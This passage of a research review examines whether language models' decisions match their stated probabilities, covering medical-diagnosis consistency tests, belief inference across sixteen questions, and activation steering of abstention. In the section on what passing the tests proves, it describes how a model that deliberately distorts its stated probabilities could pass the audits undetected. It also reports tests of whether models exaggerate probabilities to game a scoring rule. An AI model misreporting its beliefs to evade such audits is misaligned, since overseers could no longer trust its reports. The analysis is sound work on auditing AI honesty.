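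The prompt also didn't specify a penalty for a bad call or how far from 50% a probability should be before the model made a call, so answering with 57% broke no rule. Most of the commitments were cautious. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% counted, the commitment rate under the full panel would be 7.5% instead of 54.0%. The panel mainly made the models willing to give a hedged forecast where they had previously said that nobody could know.

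Those forecasts were poor. When the models gave a 55–65% chance of a rise, the price rose only 35% of the time. Aggarwal calls the probabilities anti-predictive, but if that pattern were stable, anyone could have made money by betting against the models, and the questions would not have been unpredictable. The models tended to extrapolate recent trends and agreed with one another 90% of the time, so a few trend reversals among the 40 cases could have made nearly all the models wrong at once.

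The averages also hide large differences between models. In the test with invented data, three Claude models accounted for almost all of the effect. Three other models, two of them from OpenAI, committed nearly every time whatever the panel contained, and four never committed. One of those four, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly produced output that Aggarwal's software couldn't read, which counted as not committing. These differences changed with the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 46% of the full panels in the invented-data test but never in another set of questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 13% to 86%.

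The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher and uses one response per model and case. Aggarwal has released the code and all the model outputs, so others can check the analysis, but they cannot tell from the outputs how much the result depends on the prompt. Aggarwal chose the prompt after pilot runs in which adding a phrase such as "50 = coin flip" or offering an explicit "unknowable" option suppressed the effect.

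## Diagnoses that reveal more than the stated probability

A model that ignores the penalties set by Wang and colleagues could still be acting on its own probabilities but following its own preferences. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that don't require knowing a model's preferences. They applied the tests to medical diagnosis and found that the models' diagnoses contained information about the patients that their stated probabilities left out. They later revised the paper and retitled it *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, and some results differ between the versions.

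### Four diagnosis tasks

The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. The heart patients came from hospital records and the diabetes patients from a US telephone survey. For fever and colic, an expert in paediatric medicine had built statistical models of how symptoms relate to illness. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on each task, for 16 pairs of model and task. The language models date from 2025 or earlier.

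Each prompt described a patient in a sentence, such as a man aged 50 to 69, in hospital, with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram. In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it answered two questions about the same patient: whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. Yamin and colleagues counted a "no" to the first question as deferring, so the possible actions were to diagnose the condition, diagnose its absence, or defer. They used 200 patients per task and repeated everything five times, giving 1,000 records for each pair.

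The printed decision prompt doesn't mention any consequences of the diagnosis, and it defines "yes" as the patient being likely to have the condition. The diagnosis is therefore close to a second, cruder statement of belief. It should be easier for a model to keep a diagnosis consistent with its stated probability than a decision to operate or send someone home.

### What the diagnosis should not add

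The sufficiency test checks whether a model's diagnoses still help predict who is ill among patients to whom it gave the same probability. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and 30 of them are ill, so the probability is perfectly calibrated. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses 40 of the 100 as ill. Of those 40, 18 are ill (45%), compared with 12 of the other 60 (20%).

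These 100 patients have the same stated probability, yet the diagnoses partly separate the ill from the healthy. If the model had chosen the 40 at random, about 30% of each group would have been ill, and a gap as large as 25 points would occur only about one time in a hundred. Something in the patients' descriptions evidently affected the diagnoses without being reflected in the stated probability.

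Preferences can't explain this pattern. A model that is very averse to missing an illness might diagnose it at 10%, and one that is averse to unnecessary treatment might wait until 80%. But each would treat patients with the same number alike, apart from random variation that has nothing to do with their health. Preferences can affect how many of the 100 patients the model diagnoses as ill, but they can't make the patients who really are ill more likely to be among them. The same is true of a risk-averse model that treats every 30% as if it were 40%, because it does so for all 100. If p is the stated probability, a the action and θ the patient's true condition, sufficiency requires that

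Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p).

In words, once the stated probability is known, learning whether the patient is ill doesn't help to predict what the model did.

This argument assumes that the model's preferences concern only the action and whether the patient is ill. A model might instead diagnose older patients at a lower probability of illness because an untreated illness is more dangerous for them. If its stated probabilities also understate how often older patients are ill, its diagnoses will give information about who is ill beyond those probabilities, even though the model has no better estimate than the one it stated.

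### How large the failures were

Yamin and colleagues measured violations of sufficiency in two ways. They first estimated the conditional mutual information, which is how much learning the true condition reduces uncertainty about the action once the stated probability is known. It is zero if sufficiency holds. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.42, and the 95% confidence interval was above zero for all 16 pairs.

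They also trained a program to predict the model's action, first from the stated probability alone and then with the true condition added. They scored the program by its log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the action the model took. The log-loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.22 if it was 80%. The prediction gain is the percentage by which adding the true condition lowers the average log-loss. In the example with 100 patients, an ideal program would have a prediction gain of only about 5%, so a small percentage can reflect a large difference between patients.

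The first version of the paper reports these gains, in percent:

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Colic | 14.8 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Fever | 12.7 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 22.8 |
| Diabetes | 2.8 | 0.2 | 12.3 | −2.4 |

A negative gain means the extra variable made predictions slightly worse on new data. In an earlier version, 12 of the 16 gains were reliably above zero. GPT-5's gains were smaller with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning on every task. No model did well on every task, and DeepSeek had both the largest gain and the smallest. In the current version, only eight gains are reliably above zero. The largest, for Llama on diabetes, has a confidence interval from 21% to 39%.

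The two measures sometimes disagree sharply. If the prediction programs were ideal, the fall in log-loss would equal the conditional mutual information. With three possible actions, an ideal program's log-loss is at most ln 3, or about 1.10, so Llama's 0.6% reduction in log-loss on colic corresponds to less than 0.01. The direct estimate for Llama on colic was 0.42, the highest for any pair. Either the program missed a very strong relationship or the direct estimate is inflated.

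Inflation is plausible because the 1,000 records describe only 200 patients. The five repetitions for a patient share one true condition and often one diagnosis, so treating them as independent can make a coincidence among a few patients look like a pattern. As a safeguard, the prediction programs described in the current version's appendix are never trained and tested on the same patient. The possible inflation makes the finding that all 16 pairs failed less secure than the finding that some failed by a wide margin.

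Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the patients' recorded features, such as age, could explain the failures. They gave these features to both prediction programs, and in the first version the true condition still improved predictions for 12 of the 16 pairs. They conclude that context doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. But the models were given only these features and never the true condition, so once a program has fully accounted for the features, the true condition cannot help predict a model's action, whatever the model believes. The remaining gains more likely mean that the program had too few patients to fully learn how the features affected the diagnoses. So this check can't rule out preferences that depend on a patient's age or other features.

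### Noise and rounding

A model can fail the sufficiency test because its stated probability is noisy. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the answers had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, ranging from 4 for Llama on diabetes to 17 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on colic. Suppose a model's underlying estimates for two patients are 20% and 45%, but it writes 30% for both. If the diagnoses depend on the underlying estimates, the model will diagnose the second patient more often, and that patient is also more likely to be ill.

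Averaging the five answers for each patient would cut this variation by more than half, so repeating the test with averages would show how much of the failure is noise. In a later study that builds on both tests, Smolin and Wilder infer a model's hidden belief from many of its answers. They find that the actions of capable models typically reveal little about the outcome beyond that belief.

Rounding could cause failures in a similar way, and models round heavily. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in answers to exam, mathematics and trivia questions. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 whole numbers available. Llama 4 Scout, which Yamin and colleagues also tested, used 24. These figures are for verbal confidence, and models may round the probability of a disease differently.

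Ordinary rounding has only a small effect, however. Suppose half of the patients at a stated 30% have a true probability of 26% and the other half 34%, and the model's unrounded estimates are accurate. Even if the model diagnoses everyone in the second half as ill and nobody in the first, the prediction gain is only about 0.5%. To produce the 45% and 20% groups in the earlier example, the model would have to write 30% for estimates 25 points apart. Rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 could explain the smallest failures, but not gains of 10% or 20%.

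Much coarser rounding could have a larger effect. Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities with isotonic regression, which replaces each value with an observed rate of illness and merges neighbouring values whenever the higher value would otherwise get the lower rate. The conditional mutual information rose for 15 of the 16 pairs. For GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease, it rose from 0.08 to 0.33. They conclude that miscalibration alone doesn't explain the failures. But the increase suggests that merging different probabilities can make a failure look much larger, so a model that wrote only a few distinct values might fail badly for that reason.

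Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the stated probability misses something that affects the action. If the fraud agent had the same problem, a company that saw several suppliers rated at 85% couldn't tell which ones the agent was more likely to report, even though its choices might be far from random.

### Whether choices move in one direction

Sufficiency alone is easy to satisfy. An agent that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass, because its actions would be unrelated to who was ill. The monotonicity test also requires choices to shift in one direction as the stated probability rises.

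With two actions, the reason lies in the same comparison of costs that gives the fraud agent its threshold. If C_missed is now the cost of missing an illness and C_false the cost of diagnosing one in a healthy patient, the expected advantage of diagnosing illness is

p × C_missed − (1 − p) × C_false,

which is a straight line in p. The two costs determine its slope and where it crosses zero, but they can't make it rise and then fall. Suppose a model diagnosed illness in 10% of the patients to whom it gave a probability of 20%, in 60% of those at 50%, and in 30% of those at 80%. No pair of costs would make these choices consistent with the stated probabilities.

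Deferring complicates the test because it is a middle option. A sensible model might rarely defer at 5%, often at 50%, and rarely again at 95%. In the first version, Yamin and colleagues therefore compared two actions at a time and ignored patients who received the third. This requires the extra assumption that removing one option wouldn't change the relative odds of the other two.

When the models chose between diagnosing illness and diagnosing health, 15 of the 16 pairs had no significant violations. The exception was Llama on diabetes, where half of the comparisons between groups of probabilities went in the wrong direction. Eight pairs had violations involving deferral, but GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations of any kind.

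The current version drops the extra assumption and tests all three actions together. Each action gets a score for how much better it turns out when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average score must never fall as the stated probability rises. With natural preferences, diagnosing health might score 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing illness 1. Suppose that at a stated 20% the model diagnoses health in 70% of patients and defers on 30%, for an average score of 0.15. At a stated 50%, it diagnoses health in 20%, defers on 60% and diagnoses illness in 20%, for an average of 0.5.

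Since the model's real preferences are unknown, the method searches all possible scores between 0 and 1 for the set that maximizes the smallest change in the average score from one group of probabilities to the next. The margin is the smallest change under that set. Some preferences would make the choices shift consistently in one direction if the margin is positive, but none would if it is negative. The margin was strictly positive for nine pairs, compatible with zero for six, and negative for one, which is a violation.

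Most of the stated probabilities were therefore sensibly related to the diagnoses, even where they were incomplete. The model gave the probability and the diagnosis in separate contexts, so the written number can't have produced the diagnosis. The results better fit a shared cause, in which some assessment of the patient affects both answers and the stated probability expresses only part of that assessment.

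A model with very strange preferences can pass the tests. Because the search in the current version also considers reversed scores, a model would pass if it diagnosed illness less often as its stated probability rose. Passing both tests, like having a perfect AUROC, doesn't show that a model follows its instructed threshold, so auditors would have to check that separately.

Agreement between a model's probabilities and its actions is also different from agreement among the probabilities themselves. If a model says that half of a group of patients smoke, and gives the smokers a 40% probability of illness and the non-smokers 20%, it should give a random member of the group 30%. Yamin and colleagues tested this consistency, and the models typically did much worse than a statistical program trained on the true probabilities. The models that did best on the decision tests weren't consistently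 better on this one.

### What passing both tests would prove

The current version of the paper includes an equivalence theorem about agents that choose approximately the best action given their beliefs and preferences, with some randomness that doesn't depend on the particular patient. A set of stated probabilities, actions and true conditions passes both tests if and only if such an agent, with exactly the stated probabilities as its beliefs, could have produced it.

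One direction follows from the arguments above, since any such agent must satisfy both sufficiency and monotonicity. To prove the other direction, Yamin and colleagues construct an imaginary agent whose belief about each patient is the probability that the model stated. At each stated probability, the agent chooses each action as often as the model did. Monotonicity guarantees that some set of preferences makes these frequencies the best choice. Sufficiency guarantees that the agent's diagnoses are related to real illness in the same way as the model's, because neither contains any information about the illness beyond the stated probability.

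The theorem doesn't show that the model is such an agent. Suppose a model deliberately states half its real estimate, so that 60% becomes 30% and 80% becomes 40%. It diagnoses illness whenever its real estimate is above 50%, or whenever its stated probability is above 25%. If it states the same probability for two patients, its real estimates for them are also the same, so it passes the sufficiency test. It also passes the monotonicity test, because it diagnoses illness more often as the stated probability rises. To an outside observer, it looks like an honest model that gives extra weight to avoiding missed illnesses.

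Neither test will detect a distortion that keeps different estimates different and preserves their order. Comparing the stated probabilities with outcomes might expose it, since about 60% of the patients at a stated 30% would turn out to be ill if the real estimates were accurate. But that comparison couldn't distinguish a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake. The tests are better at detecting selective misreporting. If a model understated the probability for only some patients but diagnosed according to its real estimates, patients with the same stated probability would have different real estimates, and the diagnoses would reveal the difference.

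The first version also includes some evidence on whether models change their stated probabilities when the scoring rule gives them a reason to. In one prompt, Yamin and colleagues told the models that their loss would be the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. This rule rewards exaggeration. A model that thinks illness is 30% likely has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 if it writes 30%, but only 0.30 if it writes 0. Another prompt used the squared difference, which gives a model the lowest expected loss when it writes the probability it believes.

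Under the absolute rule, GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers differed from their usual ones by about 6 to 11 points, which is similar to how much they vary when the same prompt is repeated. Llama's changed by about 22 points, but they changed just as much under the squared rule, so the change doesn't seem aimed at improving its score. These models apparently didn't adjust their numbers to exploit the scoring rule. However, they may not have inferred that exaggerating would improve their scores, and they didn't also have to make a diagnosis in the same conversation, which they could have justified by raising or lowering the number.

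## One underlying belief inferred from sixteen questions

A model's stated probability varies from one answer to the next, so a mismatch between one stated probability and one decision may just reflect an unusual answer. Smolin and Wilder reduced this problem by asking models sixteen questions about every case and testing whether a single hidden number could account for all the answers. A single number fit the most capable models' answers well, which makes this September 2026 study the strongest evidence so far that such models act in line with the probabilities they state.

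### The cases and the questions

The nine models were DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, three sizes of Gemma 3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna is the cheap version and Terra the middle one, below the flagship Sol, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. In kidney screening, the model read a profile with details such as a person's age, weight and smoking, and the unknown was whether the person had chronic kidney disease. Werewolf is a party game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model read a game up to a certain turn, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third domain, the model read the materials of a survey experiment and forecast which of two conditions would produce the higher average answer. In one of these experiments,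 people read a news story about either rising share prices or mobile networks, then rated how well blue-collar workers were doing.

Three of the sixteen questions asked how likely the event was, once as a number, once as a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One asked, depending on the scenario, whether to screen the patient, vote against the player, or prioritise one of the conditions for a further experiment. The remaining twelve expressed each of four thresholds as a minimum probability, as a comparison of how bad the two possible errors would be, and as a bet.

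If a bet gains r points when the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, the probability threshold for accepting it is 1/(r + 1). The threshold for screening is the same if the penalty for a missed illness is r times the penalty for a needless screening. Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

### From a hidden number to a choice

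If a model screens a patient when the threshold is 5% or 10% but not when it is 20% or 33.3%, its choices suggest a belief somewhere between 10% and 20%. A stated probability of 14% would fit this pattern, and one of 60% would not. Smolin and Wilder turned this reasoning into a statistical model that gives each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies randomly around z, so on average the two are equal. The chance P that the model chooses to act follows a logistic formula:

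ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z/(1 − z)).

Smolin and Wilder used the answers to estimate constants α and β for each of the thirteen decision questions, separately for each language model and domain. They required β to be positive, so a higher belief always makes action more likely. They didn't build the instructed threshold into the formula, so the estimate of where the language model starts to act depends only on its answers.

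The implied threshold is the value of z at which P is one half. The left side is then ln 1 = 0, so ln(z/(1 − z)) = −α/β. For example, if α is 3 and β is 1.5, −α/β is −2 and z is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. If the instructions were to act above 10%, this model's threshold would be slightly too high.

It would also be erratic, because it would act on about 20% of cases where z is 5% and 72% of cases where z is 20%. Multiplying both constants by four leaves the implied threshold unchanged but lowers the first figure to nearly zero and raises the second to about 98%. A model can therefore have an implied threshold close to the instructed one without reliably following the rule in individual cases.

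### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. For each test case, they estimated z using only the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then estimated z using only the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. The predictions were generally more accurate for more capable models. They were also more accurate for these models in domains and framings that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the constants, so predicting a capable model's answers required less knowledge of how it behaves in each setting.

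A single stated probability often predicted an answer nearly as well as all fifteen other answers together. Smolin and Wilder predicted each answer from the stated probability and then from the fifteen other answers, and compared how far each prediction's AUROC exceeded 0.5. If the fifteen answers gave an AUROC of 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the fifteen answers' predictive performance. The best models scored above 90% on this measure, while weak models did significantly worse.

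The percentage doesn't measure how good the predictions were, since AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.59 would also give 90%. It matters for the best models because their decisions were also predictable. For these models, asking once for a number gives most of the information that asking many questions would.

A gap between belief and action could arise because a model reports one assessment and acts on another. To test this, Smolin and Wilder added a second hidden number for each case, which should improve the predictions if the two assessments differ much. The predictions hardly changed. Smolin and Wilder had only about 320 cases in each domain to estimate the constants, so they could have missed a small difference between the assessments, but a large one should have shown up.

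Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' hidden beliefs nearly satisfy the sufficiency condition of Yamin and colleagues, but inferred those beliefs partly from the decisions they were testing.

### The same threshold in three framings

A model's decisions can be predictable and still break the threshold it was instructed to use. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) checks consistency against a threshold taken from the model's own behaviour. It infers from emergency triage decisions how heavily a model seems to weigh one error against the other, then checks how often the decisions match the model's own probabilities under that weighting. Smolin and Wilder's comparison of implied and instructed thresholds is stricter because the prompt fixes the right answer.

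In the plots for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra, Terra's implied thresholds were the closest to the instructed ones and Gemma's were the furthest. The weaker models also acted at different levels of belief depending on whether the prompt gave a threshold, costs or a bet. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another framing. These differences largely disappeared in Terra.

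Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the reluctance to bet. The models in their study could decline the bet, as a cautious person might. Risk aversion couldn't explain why models bet on the wrong side in the experiment by Pal and colleagues.

Terra's result also helps address a gap in the tests by Yamin and colleagues, which a model could pass even if it always stated half its real estimate. If told to screen patients at 10%, such a model would start screening at a real estimate of 10%, which it would state as 5%, so its implied threshold would be 5%. Terra's implied thresholds were close to the instructed ones, so it probably wasn't distorting its stated probabilities this way in these tasks, unless it also misapplied the thresholds by just enough to hide the distortion.

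Framing can still sway capable models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often models chose a safe option when the prompt described the outcomes as gains and when it described them as losses. The models could also open cards with further information. In a balanced comparison, the two rates were reliably within 10 percentage points of each other in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and number of cards allowed. The wording still swayed the model in 10 combinations, and the other 6 were inconclusive. This kind of framing differs from the three that Smolin and Wilder used, so Terra's consistency may not extend to it.

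### The same case after different reasoning

Good predictions don't require a shared state inside the model. Its probability and its decision might match because both depend on the same profile. Similarly, if one doctor only gave probabilities and another only decided whom to screen, they would agree about many of the kidney patients even if they had never met. Both would notice that an elderly person with diabetes is at greater risk than a healthy young adult.

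Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment is more informative because it keeps the case fixed and varies the reasoning. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, were tested on 30 cases from each domain, with five different chains of reasoning per case and five requests for a probability after each chain. This gave 750 answers per domain from each model. The chain accounted for about half the variation in a model's answers to the same case. For example, the chain would account for half if the answers averaged 10% after one chain and 30% after another, with a standard deviation of 10 points around each average.

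In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder wrote 20 chains of reasoning for each case and asked all sixteen questions after every chain, each in a separate conversation. Within a case, only the reasoning differed before the final question, so it must have caused the differences in answers between chains. Likelihood answers and decisions usually predicted each other better when both followed the same chain, but answers that followed a different chain about the same case still had some predictive value.

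The reasoning text therefore moves the stated probability and the decision together, which makes it a shared cause that an observer can read. However, the prompt for the reasoning asked how likely the event was, so a chain might end with a verdict such as "this seems fairly unlikely", which both the probability and the decision then followed. Removing such verdicts from the text would show how much of the effect depends on them. Smolin and Wilder also ran this experiment on only two models, neither from the GPT-5.6 series, so it is unclear whether the result holds for the most coherent models.

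The inferred belief could belong to the model or to a particular conversation. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people are talking to something tied to a particular conversation, which has "quasi-beliefs", rather than to the model in the abstract. The branching experiment gives some support to both possibilities, because conversations with the same model tend to agree, but the reasoning in each one also affects the outcome.

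### Whether this amounts to belief

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number a degree of belief. They draw on interpretationism, a view developed by the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, which holds that something has beliefs if an observer can make sense of its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Heddy, who boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions. An observer can make sense of both actions by supposing that she thinks a hurricane may be coming. Dennett holds that having the belief consists entirely in fitting such a pattern.

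Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs?* adds that to count as having beliefs, a system must be predictable as an at least somewhat rational agent, with the beliefs it ought to have given its information. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a clock is highly predictable but has no beliefs. Without some such standard of rationality, an observer could explain any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires. The formula for choices includes a small part of this standard, since it requires action to become more likely as belief rises.

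Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most contemporary philosophers of mind broadly accept a different view, representationalism. On this view, a belief involves a representation in the mind, and beliefs are commonly thought to help cause behaviour. Accurate predictions may be evidence of such a representation, but they aren't one themselves. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) looks for more direct evidence and reports that changing a model's internal activity along directions associated with truth reliably changes what it does. Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that such methods are too fragile and that researchers should start from behaviour.

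A sceptic can also treat talk of belief as convenient shorthand. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) compares it to saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park, which is harmless as long as nobody takes it literally. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that scientists generally do mean such claims literally, but it distinguishes measuring a model's own confidence from getting calibrated probabilities from the model. A model might produce good probabilities by imitating a well-calibrated person.

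Even if interpretationism is right, it doesn't settle whether stated probabilities drive decisions. On that view, a model can have a 12% belief without any internal quantity of 12% existing before it chooses. A company could therefore accept that its fraud agent has beliefs and still not know whether the number in the agent's report influenced the decision to send the report.

### A shared cause and low thresholds

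The statistical model assumes that one underlying belief, z, separately produces the stated probability and every decision, so a good fit can't show that the stated probability produces a decision. Like the betting experiment, the study can't detect whether a language model chose its stated probability to match a decision it had already made.

Stated numbers may still have driven some of the decisions. Every prompt told the model to reason before answering, so a model with a 5% threshold might have written that the patient's risk was about 8%, compared the two figures and recommended screening. Or it might have gone straight from the patient's profile to the recommendation. Smolin and Wilder's analysis used only the final answers, which would look the same in both cases.

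The thresholds were also much lower than a strict rule about evidence would set. Low thresholds make sense when a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed case. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the example of a student who may drop out, where unnecessary support counts as a loss of 100 and failing to help as a loss of 1,000. The threshold is then 100/1,100, or about 9%. When the decision is whether to accuse a supplier of fraud, a false alarm does more harm than a missed case, and the main danger is an agent that acts too readily. Such an agent can act at most 5 percentage points below a 5% threshold, but as much as 90 points below a 90% threshold. Close agreement at low thresholds is therefore weak evidence that an agent would avoid this error at high ones.

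The forecasting task partly makes up for this. If the model must prioritise condition A whenever A has at least a 10% chance of producing the higher average, it may choose B only when it is more than 90% sure that A won't. But the prompt never states this as a strict requirement for choosing B, and a model may treat "at least 10%" differently from "at least 90%".

Wang and colleagues did test thresholds above 90%, and the models mostly ignored them. But those models had to withhold their own answers, which may be harder than applying a rule to a decision about someone else's kidneys. Moon has some evidence for this from small open models. When the prompt supplied the probability that the model's answer was correct, raising the instructed threshold by 40 percentage points raised the implied threshold by only 7 to 31 points in two families of models, and lowered it in a third. When Moon removed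 the question and left only the probability and threshold to compare, average compliance rose from 0.04 to 0.18, where 1 means following the threshold exactly. Compliance was still poor, and the test without a question used only one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold.

Smolin and Wilder's design would work equally well with thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95% if it used different cases. Only 18% of the kidney patients in the test set had the disease, so a model would rarely have good reason to be 90% sure that a patient had it.

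## Changing a model's internal confidence to change whether it answers

Smolin and Wilder predicted models' decisions from a hidden belief, but they didn't alter the belief to see whether the decisions changed too. Kumaran and colleagues tried something close to this in a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B just before it chose whether to answer a question, and its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5% depending on the direction of the change. The activity they changed clearly caused the model to answer or abstain, but it is less clear whether that activity was confidence.

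### Confidence measured before abstaining was possible

In Phase 1, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 four-option factual questions adapted from SimpleQA, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The prompt asked for a single digit, from which the researchers calculated token confidence. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its answer and asked for its verbal confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Neither prompt mentioned abstaining, so the confidence measures could not reflect a decision to abstain.

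Phase 2 repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question did have one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and was 69.1% accurate on the rest, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all. Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4%, so the results apply to models that readily abstain when a prompt encourages it.

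GPT-4o tended to abstain when its token confidence in Phase 1 had been low. Around the middle of the fitted curve, 10 more points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. To check whether it was simply avoiding certain kinds of question, Kumaran and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs, how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, and what the question was about. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any of these.

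Even so, most of the variation remained unexplained. Confidence alone closed about 11% of the gap between a prediction based only on the overall abstention rate and a perfect prediction.

Kumaran and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's implied threshold at about 77%, compared with 38% for Gemma. The 77% is uncertain, because their regression with confidence as the only predictor gives a threshold of about 56%. In that regression, the log-odds of abstaining are 2.746 − 4.871 × confidence, so the model abstains half the time when its confidence is 2.746/4.871.

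### Steering the model towards answering or abstaining

Phase 3 used activation steering. As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a long list of numbers at every token, and later layers work from the result. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to that list while the model runs. If the vector represents something that affects behaviour, adding it and subtracting it should push the behaviour in opposite directions.

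To build the vector, Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's activity at the last token of the Phase 2 prompt, immediately before it chose. For each question, they calculated a margin:

margin = token confidence in the best of the four answers − token confidence in abstaining.

The researchers selected 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low ones, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. They averaged the activity in each group and subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin one to get the vector. The digits 1 to 4 were about equally common in both groups, so that the vector wouldn't simply represent a particular digit.

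They then added or subtracted this vector at various strengths on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, both averaged over layers 30 to 40. The steering changed the model's internal activity by at most about 6% of its typical size.

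Disruption alone is unlikely to explain the effect, because the effect reversed when the vector's sign was flipped and grew with the vector's strength. But Kumaran and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect depended on the direction they chose.

Steering changed how readily Gemma answered, but the extra abstentions did little to filter out wrong answers. Gemma was right on 53.7% of the questions it answered when it answered nearly everything, and on 59.2% when it withheld two-thirds of its answers.

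### Whether the vector carries confidence or the choice

The margin is a doubtful measure of confidence because it also determines the choice. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained whenever the margin was below zero. In the low-margin group, the best answer had an average token confidence of 0.29 and abstaining had 0.27, so Gemma had almost abstained on these questions. The vector may therefore represent an inclination to choose option 5 rather than an assessment of whether the answer is right.

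It probably contains some of each. Leaving out abstention, the best answer's share of the probability on the four real answers, calculated from the group averages, was about 73% (0.64/0.88) in the high-margin group and 40% (0.29/0.73) in the low-margin group. So the groups also differed in how strongly Gemma favoured one answer over the other three.

Kumaran and colleagues offer evidence that steering shifted confidence. When steering raised token confidence in the best answer, the probability of abstaining fell, and vice versa, with a correlation of −0.89. But the five probabilities must add up to 1, so an increase in one must reduce the total of the others.

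Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining (option 5) had 0.25. Suppose an intervention only makes option 5 more attractive, raising its probability to 0.40. The total for the four real answers then falls from 0.75 to 0.60, and if they keep their proportions, the best answer falls from 0.37 to about 0.30. The best answer still has about 49% of the probability given to the real answers, as before, so its fall from 0.37 to 0.30 doesn't show a loss of confidence.

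The best answer's share would therefore be a better test. Kumaran and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to compare Phases 1 and 2 but don't report it for the steered runs. They also don't report whether the vector changes token confidence in the Phase 1 prompt, where Gemma can't abstain, or the verbal confidence Gemma gives in a separate conversation. If the vector represents confidence, it should change both.

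Kumaran dealt with part of this problem in his later study, which used the newer Gemma 4 31B. He recorded the model's activity just after its answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. He built one vector by contrasting the activity for the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and built a second in the same way from token confidence. He then removed from each vector the part that lay along the other.

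He added these vectors at the end of a later prompt, which showed the model its answer and asked it to choose A to commit or B to abstain. The model abstained more often when steered towards low verbal confidence and less often when steered towards high, though the second effect was smaller, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The vector from token confidence also changed how often it abstained.

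Kumaran recorded the activity when the model had no option to abstain, so neither vector could have come from a preference for that option. This considerably strengthens the causal claim, though the vectors could still represent a general readiness to commit to an answer rather than an estimate that it is correct. The steering was also stronger than in the first study, at 12% of the activity's size.

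The result may not carry over to Gemma 3. Kumaran didn't try to separate the effects of the verbal and token confidence vectors in that model because they pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity was about 0.80, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

### What the mediation analysis can show

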